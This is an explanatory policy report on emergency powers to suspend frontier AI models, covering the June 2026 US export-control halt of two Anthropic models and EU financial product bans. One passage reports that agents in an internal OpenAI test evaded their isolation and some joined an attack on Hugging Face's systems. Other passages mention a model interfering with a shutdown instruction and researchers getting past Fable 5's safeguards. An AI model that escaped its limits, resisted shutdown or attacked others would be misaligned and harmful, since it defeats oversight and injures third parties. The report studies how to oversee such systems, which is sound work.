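# Emergency suspension powers over frontier AI releases, within and across borders

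## What is an emergency suspension power, and what can it stop?

An emergency suspension power lets a public authority quickly and temporarily stop or restrict a product or activity before the facts are settled. Governments hold such powers over aircraft, medicines and financial products. In artificial intelligence, the power would mostly apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined these as highly capable models that could threaten public safety, but acknowledged that a regulator would need a more precise definition. Legislators usually set a numerical threshold. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that is not yet law, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and are held by companies that earn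 at least $500 million a year from them.

The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 was based on export-control law. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, no American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system.

Suspension differs from a permanent ban, a licence and a fine. A permanent ban is a final decision, whereas a suspension leaves open the model's return. Most suspension orders are also provisional, meaning that the authority acts on preliminary evidence and must later confirm, change or drop the order. Under a licence requirement, the developer can't release a model until the authority agrees, whereas a suspension usually applies to a model that is already out, so the authority must act to stop it. A fine doesn't itself stop the model, though the threat of one is often used to enforce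 a suspension order.

To a company, a court injunction can look the same as a suspension order, but a judge issues it, normally at a claimant's request. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. On that model, it paused any internal work that did not meet new security controls. Perez notes that development continued. No outside authority had a say in the terms of the pause.

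### The parts of a suspension order

Anyone who drafts such a power has to decide who may act, on what trigger, with what expert advice, how widely and for how long. They also have to decide whom the authority must notify, who reviews the order and what ends it. The example order below covers all of these points. Its country, company and model are invented.

Suppose the Director of an Office for AI Safety issues an emergency order at 14:00 on 3 March under section 12 of the AI Safety Act. The Director has reasonable grounds to believe that Larch 4, a model operated by Larch Systems, gives users working instructions for breaking into the control software of water utilities, and that serious harm is likely within days. That morning, the Technical Panel reproduced the fault in nine of ten attempts, and it advises that no filter now available prevents it. The order requires Larch Systems to refuse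 all requests to Larch 4 from users in the country from 18:00 that day, whether they arrive through its own services or through a reseller. Listed hospitals may continue to use the model until 10 March, and the order does not restrict earlier Larch models. The order expires at 18:00 on 24 March unless the Director renews it on fresh evidence, and the Director will lift it early if the Panel confirms that Larch Systems has corrected the fault. Within 24 hours, the Director will send the order, with reasons, to listed foreign authorities. Larch Systems may ask the Director to reconsider within 48 hours and may appeal to the Tribunal within 14 days, but neither step delays the order.

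Real laws differ on each of these clauses. Many officials cannot act alone and at once, as the invented Director does. Under US workplace safety law, an inspector who finds workers in imminent danger may only inform them and their employer and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. The Clean Air Act gives the environmental regulator more power, allowing it to issue its own order for up to sixty days when a lawsuit is not practicable. Perez describes both laws.

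The trigger is the finding that allows an official to use the power. It may concern expected harm or something that has already happened. The Director relies on harm that she expects. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. These incidents include a model's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down, which might happen well before anyone is hurt.

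The Technical Panel is an expert body that assesses the evidence and advises the Director, who signs any suspension order. The protection this offers depends on whether the Panel can run its own tests, because a panel that sees only the developer's results will tend to share the developer's view of the problem.

A suspension power can cover more than a full shutdown. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's options into five groups: blocking certain users, capping how often people may use the model, disabling a capability, forbidding a use, and shutting the model down. The paper was written for companies, but an authority could order any of these measures. Exemptions need care. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company considers keeping trusted customers connected while it cuts off everyone else, but decides against it because attackers could break into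 the trusted accounts and keep using the model. Exempting the hospitals in Annex A poses the same risk.

If the order has an expiry date, or sunset, the Director must find fresh evidence or let it lapse, whereas an order without one stays in force until Larch Systems persuades her to lift it. The clause on notice requires that other authorities be notified, and a law may also require notice to users, as the U.S. House of Representatives bill does. Under the same bill, a company's request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. If it did, any company could temporarily undo an emergency stop by objecting.

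### How a model reaches its users, and who can cut it off

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and needs specialised computers to run. Most users have hosted access, which means the model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company and users send it requests. Some use the developer's own app, while others write software that sends requests through an API, an interface that one program uses to call another. Cloud companies also resell access to developers' models. Other people use products built on a model, such as a bank's help desk or a hospital's note-taking tool, and may not know which developer's model they are using. When a model has open weights, the developer publishes the numbers and others run their own copies.

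| Route | Who can cut it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | The developer, for everyone or for chosen accounts | Copies on other companies' servers; the developer's internal use |
| Resale through a cloud company | The cloud company; often the developer too, through its contract or technical controls | The developer's own service; other resellers |
| Product built on the model | The product's maker; whoever supplies it with the model; an app store, for new installations | The product itself, which its maker may connect to another model |
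| Open weights | The site that offers the files; each operator, for its own copy | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |

App stores and network operators have less direct control over access to the model. An app store can refuse new downloads, but the app usually stays on phones that already have it, and the website still works. A network operator can block the service's internet addresses for its own subscribers, but some of them will get around the block.

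Cloud hosts seem to be better targets for an order, since few companies own large enough data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that closing a customer's account was highly feasible and already common practice. A host could probably also tell that a customer was running some large model, and how much computing it used. The host could not yet single out a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, though the researchers thought that further technical work might change this.

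They had in mind companies that rent out raw computing power. A cloud company that instead sells a named model from a catalogue knows which model it is serving, so it can remove that model alone when ordered to. An order to a rental company is blunter, because a developer that loses its account loses everything it runs there. The developer may then try to move to another host.

### Stopping the model and stopping access to it

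The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require companies to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce output), end user access, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. The bill treats these as separate capabilities, although the phrase "kill switch" covers all of them.

Ending user access shuts out customers, but the model may keep running inside the company. Lawyers count this internal use as deployment, with good reason. During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, with safeguards reduced, about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez treats the episode as a case of agents evading their limits. It also matters for drafting suspension orders, because an order against public access would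 not have stopped the attack.

Shutdown also has degrees. O'Brien and colleagues list four shutdown measures, which are removing the model from the market, cutting power to the servers, barring redeployment until an independent review approves it, and decommissioning, which can include destroying the model. Destroying a model is permanent, so it is not a suspension. The House bill would require a company under an order to keep the weights and operating records, which would preserve evidence and make it possible to redeploy the model later.

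Product law further distinguishes withdrawal, which ends supply, from recall, which also takes back or disables what has already been supplied. For a hosted model the two are nearly the same, because users never held a copy. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw the files in minutes but has no practical way to recall copies already downloaded. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework and called the restrictions they discuss largely unenforceable for such models.

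An order also cannot be more selective than the company's own controls allow. Anthropic cut off all its users in June 2026 because it could not sort them by nationality.

### What a halt leaves behind

An AI agent is a model joined to a program that carries out the model's output, for example by sending an email or placing an order. The model cannot act without the program, which holds the passwords. Perez finds this somewhat reassuring because the program is conventional software, so ordinary measures, such as revoking a password or closing an account, will stop it even if the model's output would work against them. But he counts at least six places where someone could intervene: the model, the program's connections to other services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms control these, and stopping any one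 of them leaves something running elsewhere.

Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing agent runs on Larch 4. At 17:50 it emails a supplier, orders forty pallets and schedules a payment for midnight. At 18:00 Larch Systems complies with the suspension order. The supplier is already loading the pallets, and the bank will still pay at midnight because it already has the instruction. The agent's program may retry when it gets no answer, or switch to another company's model if the wholesaler set it up to do so. Cutting the electricity would not stop the payment either, and might corrupt logs that an investigator would want.

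A halt can itself cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a full shutdown may break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They recommend preparing fallbacks in advance, such as a less capable model or human staff. The invented order gives hospitals a week's grace to limit such harm, but the risk from the model continues during that week.

### Why speed matters, and two ways to be wrong

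Authorities need to be able to act quickly because tests before release can miss dangers. Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. A model can also become more dangerous after it has passed its tests. O'Brien and colleagues describe how outsiders can connect the model to new tools or find better ways of instructing it, and how these discoveries can spread in much less time than the months it takes to build a new base model.

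Ordinary rulemaking requires a draft, a comment period and a final text, and produces a rule for a whole class of companies. It suits a standing requirement far better than a newly discovered fault. Courts can move quickly through interim orders, but someone has to notice an injury and pay to bring the case. In the United States, a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must also show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Full litigation is slower. Perez recounts how a dispute over whether LinkedIn could keep out a firm that was copying its pages took more than five years to resolve.

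Most AI systems that cause harm keep running. Perez had two language models from rival companies classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and resolved their disagreements using rules set in advance. In 972 incidents, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies stopped it themselves in 76 cases, administrative orders did in 58, courts in 41, platforms and cloud providers in 34, and built-in technical cut-offs in 32.

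He also found 632 cases in which a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of them the missing piece was legal or institutional authority. This is weaker support for new suspension powers than it appears, because a database of harms will miss dangers that somebody quietly averted, and because the coding rules counted deepfakes and similar content, which make up much of the collection, as legal gaps by convention. Of the 632 cases, 35 involved autonomous systems, and in 30 of those the technical means were missing. An authority with the legal power to suspend an agent might therefore find that nobody can carry out its order.

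An authority can err by suspending an activity too late or without cause. Suspending without cause is less dramatic but can be expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court faulted it for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

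As a rough rule, a suspension is worthwhile when *p* × *H* exceeds *C*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm the suspension would avert if it is, and *C* is the cost of the suspension, which is incurred whether or not the danger is real. If a twenty-day halt costs $20 million and the harm would be $1 billion, the authority should act at any probability above 2%. If five days are enough to avert the same harm, the cost falls to $5 million and the threshold to 0.5%. This is the basic case for acting on thin evidence and for keeping such suspensions short and narrow.

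The same calculation can also justify almost anything, because a large enough *H* outweighs every other number. The result then depends heavily on the estimate of *p*. The developer usually knows the most about *p*, but also has the most to lose if the estimate is high.

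## What happened when the United States suspended two AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous two of the company's models were. The government acted on its own estimate and sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. Both models then went offline worldwide for almost three weeks.

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive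 cybersecurity programme.

### From the letter to the return

Within three days of the launch, the government received a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The warning came from a company that invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's.

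At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story whose reporters had seen a copy of the letter. A law firm's analysis, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

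American citizens could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The letter arrived at 10:21 p.m. London time, when it was Saturday morning in Tokyo, so many foreign customers probably found the models gone before they learned why.

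Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and intense daily talks followed, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios saw and reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He no longer required a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

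Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This was probably because it had few users and the government could vet them by name, whereas Fable 5 had to be safe no matter who used it.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to his letter, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, quoting a Reuters report). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

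Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. This is odd, because the licence requirement no longer applied to Mythos 5 either. An informal understanding may by then have partly replaced the order.

### Two accounts of the bypass

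Both sides accepted that the Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard. They disagreed about how much it mattered.

Lutnick gave no reasons in his first letter, so the government's case comes mostly from officials' remarks. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). Sacks also wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026).

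Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). A member asked him about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it, and said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

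Anthropic's own description of its models gives some support to the government's worry. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with filters added, so a failure of those filters could matter more than a failure of a weaker model's filters.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. It said no tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. By 30 June the company had also acknowledged one case, not mentioned in its first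 statement, in which Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the danger was overstated. Spencer Fane counts more than 80 signatories, and the Atlantic Council more than 100.

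This argument concerns *H* in the rough rule for suspensions, the harm that a suspension would avert. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, switching off Fable 5 averts little harm, even if the bypass is real. But Anthropic tested what the Amazon researchers had obtained, and an attacker might have pushed the technique further. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The company was hardly neutral, and the government disclosed no specific threat that outsiders could use to check the claim.

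CAISI's view would help most here. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony, since he had named CAISI as where the department assesses such risks. But both accounts could be true, because a strong set of safeguards may still have one serious gap.

By the end of the suspension, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also causes the model to refuse harmless coding requests more often. If Sacks was right that the company had refused to act when asked, the order achieved what a request had not. Even so, it doesn't follow that everyone had to lose access to the model while engineers worked on the fix.

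### How an export rule became an off switch

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover information as well as physical shipments. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A letter about exports could therefore apply to engineers in Anthropic's own U.S. offices if they were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, since the rule does not treat either group as foreign.

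New controls normally go through a public rulemaking. To act faster, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company alone. The requirement takes effect immediately, so it works as a ban until the company gets a licence. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, whereas the one to Anthropic covered every foreigner.

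Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

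The licence requirement does not closely fit section 744.22, which concerns listed countries, because it applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement.

It was also unclear what exactly the government was controlling. The Regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick did not identify any such item in his letter. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, had covered model weights, but the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology.

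Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and access to the running model. Weights fit the law most clearly, but they stay on the company's servers when people use a hosted model. A control on them would therefore miss ordinary users and fall on foreign staff, possibly including researchers needed for the repair. Dangerous outputs, such as instructions that help someone use hacking tools, might also count as technology. But banning all foreign use to control those outputs would make sense only as a precaution, if the filters could not be trusted to block them. Lutnick's letter covered the third target, access to the running model for any purpose.

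The most disputed point is whether remote access is an export at all. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access, but the bill has not become law. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that the current statute does not cover foreign remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power.

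Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter and before its legal grounds were known, called the authority plausible on its face. The later details make it look weaker. Even if a court upheld it, export law would be an awkward way to suspend a model, because it restricts access by nationality. The letter's terms allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5, and he lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

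BIS had a more regular option. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency could set technical limits and publish a control in a temporary category for newly controlled items under the Regulations. Every developer would then know which abilities worried the government.

### Customers, allies and Congress

According to Anthropic, the public version of the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's business customers got little help from their contracts. Spencer Fane points out that the suspension fell between a short outage, for which suppliers usually owe a credit, and the long unavailability that might let a customer end the contract. The government did not consult these customers or give them notice.

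Foreign companies learned that a US government decision could end their access overnight to a tool they relied on. If access returned only for Americans, multinational firms would face a further problem, because colleagues on the same team could not all lawfully use the tool. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic could restrict fewer users under a similar order, but it would have to ask users for documents proving their citizenship or nationality.

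Other governments' reactions are harder to establish. Axios reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered from the loss of the models, but quoted no foreign official. Lutnick travelled with President Trump to the G7 summit in France within days of his letter, which gave allied leaders a chance to object in private. Analysts commented more openly. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence company RANE, warned that such restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign customers. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, linked US oversight to AI sovereignty, the question of how far a country can depend on models that another government controls.

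Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked which technical tests the decision was based on, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. The members also asked whether officials had first asked Anthropic to pause or repair the model voluntarily, and who would decide on its return. Finally, they asked whether the department had complied with a provision of the Act that requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control.

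Kessler answered part of this in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before sending an "is informed" letter. BIS can therefore impose a ban with fewer approvals than it needs to grant an exception. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

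Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with developers in Canada, sued the United States in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. It also argues that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. The order was addressed to Anthropic, so Legion stresses in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic cut off its access only because the government compelled Anthropic to.

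No ruling in the case is known. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and US courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone. They sometimes let a case continue if the defendant could easily repeat the conduct. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, which would help Legion argue for that. Unless this or another case produces a judgment, how far export law applies to hosted models will remain untested.

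### Executive Order 14409 and the delay of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which addresses the same danger through voluntary measures. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which would determine whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not define a covered model, and it states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump had called off signing an earlier version because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework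 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The change next affected OpenAI, which had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but narrowed it at the government's request, although no one had issued an order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

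These events led some critics to argue that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The fullest version of this argument is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Adam Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the government now sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may have a model, and that every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Officials had finished the framework by early August, but it was still unpublished in October, when Conner asked in Lawfare which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

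Officials' own statements support the argument that the executive order's process is barely voluntary, because companies can be penalized for staying out. When Lutnick announced the return of Fable 5, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, CNA reported. When a member of Congress asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway.

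Still, "licensing" may suggest more order than exists. A licence normally gives its holder some security, but the government suspended Fable 5 three days after release even though, according to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had let it preview the model before launch. One expert quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. The evidence for a licensing regime is also limited to two cases in a single month, although OpenAI has since submitted its Astra model for review and Altman called the process productive.

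### The June order as a suspension power

Few people in this dispute object to an emergency power as such. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process, and its chief executive had made a similar argument in an essay published days before the letter. The Center for American Progress would also give the president a clear temporary power, with safeguards. Critics say the June order lacked most of the features that make such a power reviewable.

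BIS sent the order privately and did not publish its basis. The public learned of it from Anthropic. BIS explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the Atlantic Council notes that it did not do so for this one, and the terms for ending the order were also negotiated in private. Other developers had to guess what would lead BIS to send them a similar letter.

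Anthropic also received no written finding. Section 744.22(b) depends on an unacceptable risk, but Lutnick cited the law without giving the facts that met it. A classified finding might exist, and officials could use it to defend the decision later, but Anthropic's engineers could not have used it to work out what to repair on the evening of 12 June. Kessler's reference to CAISI suggests that the department had technical advice, though he did not say what CAISI had concluded before the letter went out.

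The order also had no expiry date. The requirement applied "until further notice", and the first letter explained how to apply for a licence but set no test for lifting the order, so it was up to Anthropic to persuade the government to lift it. The controls lasted 18 days, three fewer than the hypothetical order against Larch 4 would have, but Larch Systems' customers would have known the end date from the start and could have planned around it.

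The letters, as reported, contain no provision for notifying anyone abroad, which was a serious gap in an order aimed at foreigners. Allied authorities lost a defensive tool and, as far as the letters show, received no official explanation of the fault that had caused the loss. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before launch and would have been well placed to give a second opinion on the bypass.

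The letters set out no hearing or appeal either. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, which HSF Kramer thinks may often be faster for a company in this position, and here it worked quickly. But a tribunal would have asked whether the bypass justified the order, and could have struck it down or let it stand. The negotiation also produced promises about future models. Their detailed terms are undisclosed, and Lutnick can enforce them by reinstating the ban.

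## How do financial regulators impose temporary bans?

Since January 2018, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has been able to ban or restrict a financial product throughout the European Union under Articles 40 to 43 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR). Lawyers call this power product intervention. ESMA has to notify national regulators before it acts, publish its decision and review it at set intervals. It therefore could not have taken a product off the market by private letter, as the US Commerce Department did when it suspended Anthropic's two models.

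### The conditions and the time limits

Under Article 40, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database, ESMA may act only if three conditions hold. The product or practice must raise a significant investor protection concern, or threaten market integrity or the stability of the financial system. Existing EU rules must fail to address the threat, and national regulators must not have done enough about it. ESMA may act as a precaution, before any firm has sold the product.

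The first condition is fairly loose because "significant" leaves a lot to judgement, even though the European Commission has to specify factors for ESMA to consider, such as how complex and new a product is. The other two conditions are more demanding because ESMA has to explain why nobody else's powers would be enough. Under a similar law, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in June 2026 why no other rule or agency could deal with the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards.

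ESMA must also ensure that a ban doesn't disproportionately harm investors or markets, or create regulatory arbitrage, in which business moves to firms or places the ban doesn't cover. The ban applies only to what firms do after it takes effect, so it is a withdrawal rather than a recall, and firms need not undo earlier sales. Article 41 gives the European Banking Authority the same power over structured deposits, which are deposits whose return depends on, for example, a share index.

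Article 42 gives national regulators a similar power, but their bans can be permanent. A regulator needs reasonable grounds to believe the product is dangerous in one of the ways listed in Article 40, or that a derivative distorts prices in its underlying market. It must also be satisfied that neither existing rules nor better enforcement of them would solve the problem, and that the ban is proportionate and does not discriminate against services from other member states. It must send the details and its evidence to ESMA and every other national regulator at least a month before the ban starts.

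In exceptional cases, the regulator can give 24 hours' notice instead of a month's and act provisionally for up to three months. It must still meet all the ordinary conditions and clearly establish that a month's notice would have been too slow. Because the standard of evidence is no lower, this route suits a sudden, clear danger better than one that officials only suspect.

The 24 hours run before the ban begins, whereas in the invented Larch 4 order they run after it. Advance notice lets neighbouring regulators prepare for business that moves across the border. A day's delay matters little when a product drains people's savings over months, but it could matter a great deal if attackers were already using a model.

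Under Article 43, ESMA then publishes an opinion on whether the national ban is justified and proportionate, and whether other countries need to follow. ESMA cannot veto the ban, but a regulator that acts against the opinion, or declines to act when ESMA says it should, must immediately publish a full explanation.

Legislators have since loosened the time limit on ESMA's own bans. Originally ESMA had to review a ban at least every three months, and the ban expired if ESMA did not renew it. Under an amendment that took effect in January 2022, ESMA must review a ban at least every six months, and after two renewals it may renew the ban for a year at a time. The amendment also removed the sentence on automatic expiry from Article 40, although the word "renewal" still implies that a ban ends without one. Article 45, on limits to commodity derivatives trading, still has a sentence on automatic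 expiry. ESMA's public overview, *Product Intervention*, still gives the old three-month limit.

Product intervention applies to a class of products, and Articles 40 to 43 give individual firms no right to a hearing beforehand. MiFIR has different rules for ESMA action against a named firm. For example, ESMA must hear a company that reports trading data before penalising it, unless urgent action is needed to prevent significant and imminent damage to the financial system. In that case, ESMA may adopt an interim decision and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. An order to suspend a single AI model would more closely resemble a decision against a named firm.

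### Binary options and contracts for difference

ESMA began its first use of the power about two weeks after receiving it. It targeted two products that online brokers sold to ordinary investors, or "retail clients" in the law.

A binary option pays a fixed sum if some event happens, such as a share index rising by the end of the day, and nothing otherwise. ESMA's *Product Intervention Analysis* (2018) gives the example of an option that costs €100 and pays €180 with a probability of about one half. Its expected value is 0.5 × €180 = €90, so the buyer loses €10 on average. A client who keeps staking €100 at these odds becomes less likely to be ahead, with a 50% chance after one trade, about 38% after ten and about 14% after a hundred. Some options lasted only a few minutes, so a client could make a hundred trades quickly. The broker was usually on the other side of the bet and gained when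 the client lost.

ESMA considered capping the amount a client could stake or setting a minimum term, but rejected both because the expected return would still be negative. It also considered banning sales to all clients, but decided against this because the evidence of harm concerned retail clients. It estimated that the EU had at most about 500,000 accounts. If each lost €500 a year, brokers' annual net revenue would be at most €250 million. A ban would cost brokers roughly what it saved their clients, so the case for it depended on who was losing the money and whether they understood the odds.

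Contracts for difference, or CFDs, let a client bet on the price of something without owning it. The client and the broker settle the difference between the opening and closing prices. The client puts down only a fraction of the position's value, which multiplies gains and losses. ESMA (2018) reported that 74–89% of retail accounts typically lost money in national regulators' studies, with average losses per client of €1,600 to €29,000.

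ESMA restricted CFDs rather than banning them. It capped leverage, the ratio of the position to the client's deposit, at levels ranging from 30:1 for major currencies to 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. At 30:1, a price move of just over 3% against the client wipes out the deposit, compared with 50% at 2:1. Brokers also had to close positions when an account fell to half the required deposit, absorb any loss beyond the money in the account, stop offering incentives to trade, and publish the percentage of their clients' accounts that lost money.

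ESMA's measures were temporary, but they took months to impose and were hardly an emergency response. ESMA asked for evidence on 18 January 2018 and received almost 18,500 responses in under three weeks. Its board agreed the measures on 23 March, and ESMA announced them four days later. The ban on binary options took effect on 2 July and the CFD limits on 1 August. The wait between the announcement and the start of the binary options ban was therefore longer than the three months the ban could initially last. ESMA's *Technical Advice to the Commission on the effects of product intervention measures* (2020) explains that firms needed time to change their systems, and mentions the work of translating a measure into every EU language. It also says regulators had worried about these products for many years.

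Some brokers objected that a few bad firms had caused the problem, and that ESMA should have pursued those firms instead of restricting the product. A similar objection had succeeded in court against the 2010 US drilling halt. ESMA had a better answer than the US government because it could point to high leverage and weak protection against losses across the whole European CFD market.

### Three renewals and a handover

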